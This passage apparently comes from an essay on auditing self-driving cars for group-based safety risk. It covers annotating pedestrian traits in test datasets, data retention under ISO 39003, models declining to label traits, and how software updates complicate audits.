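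Measuring risk by group also means recording who is a child, who has a disability and who has darker skin, usually without asking them. An auditor can do most of this labelling on test images instead of the fleet's daily video. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in existing datasets by age, sex, skin tone and means of transport, and checked how well the annotators agreed. Children and wheelchair users were extremely scarce in those datasets, so an auditor would have to add examples, perhaps by paying people who agree to be filmed.

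Some traits are also harder to label than others. The test set for *Bias behind the Wheel* had 20,115 age labels but only 3,513 skin tone labels. Annotators judge by appearance and may be wrong about a person's age or ethnicity. These errors matter less here than in most research on discrimination, because a detector also responds to appearance.

For cars in service, ISO 39003 recommends keeping only the driving data needed to investigate crashes and improve safety. Counts of near misses by group arguably meet that condition, and the company could delete the images once it had the counts.

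Some models refuse to name people's traits, as GPT-4o did in FairYield. This prevents only tests that rely on the model's own guesses about those traits. An auditor can still have people label the images, or stage the same crossing with different volunteers, and then record whether the model decides to stop. A refusal is not evidence of fairness, because skin tone can affect the decision even if the model never mentions it.

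Software updates are a more lasting problem. Koopman warns that any change to a car's equipment, software or operating area can make past results a poor guide to future safety. A crash-based audit that needs billions of miles of driving would cover many versions of the software and might not describe the current one. ISO 39003 states that updates to systems relevant to ethical behaviour must be certified before installation, but a full audit each time could delay urgent safety fixes.

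A practical compromise would be to run the same matched simulations and detection tests on every software version, and to repeat the track tests only if a group's results worsened or the sensors changed. Engineers might tune the software to scenes they knew, so the auditor should keep some scenes secret and replace them regularly. Koopman and Widen point out that a faulty update can affect a whole fleet at once, because every car runs the same software. Unless a fix is urgent, the company could install the new version in a few cars first and compare their near misses by group with those of the other cars.
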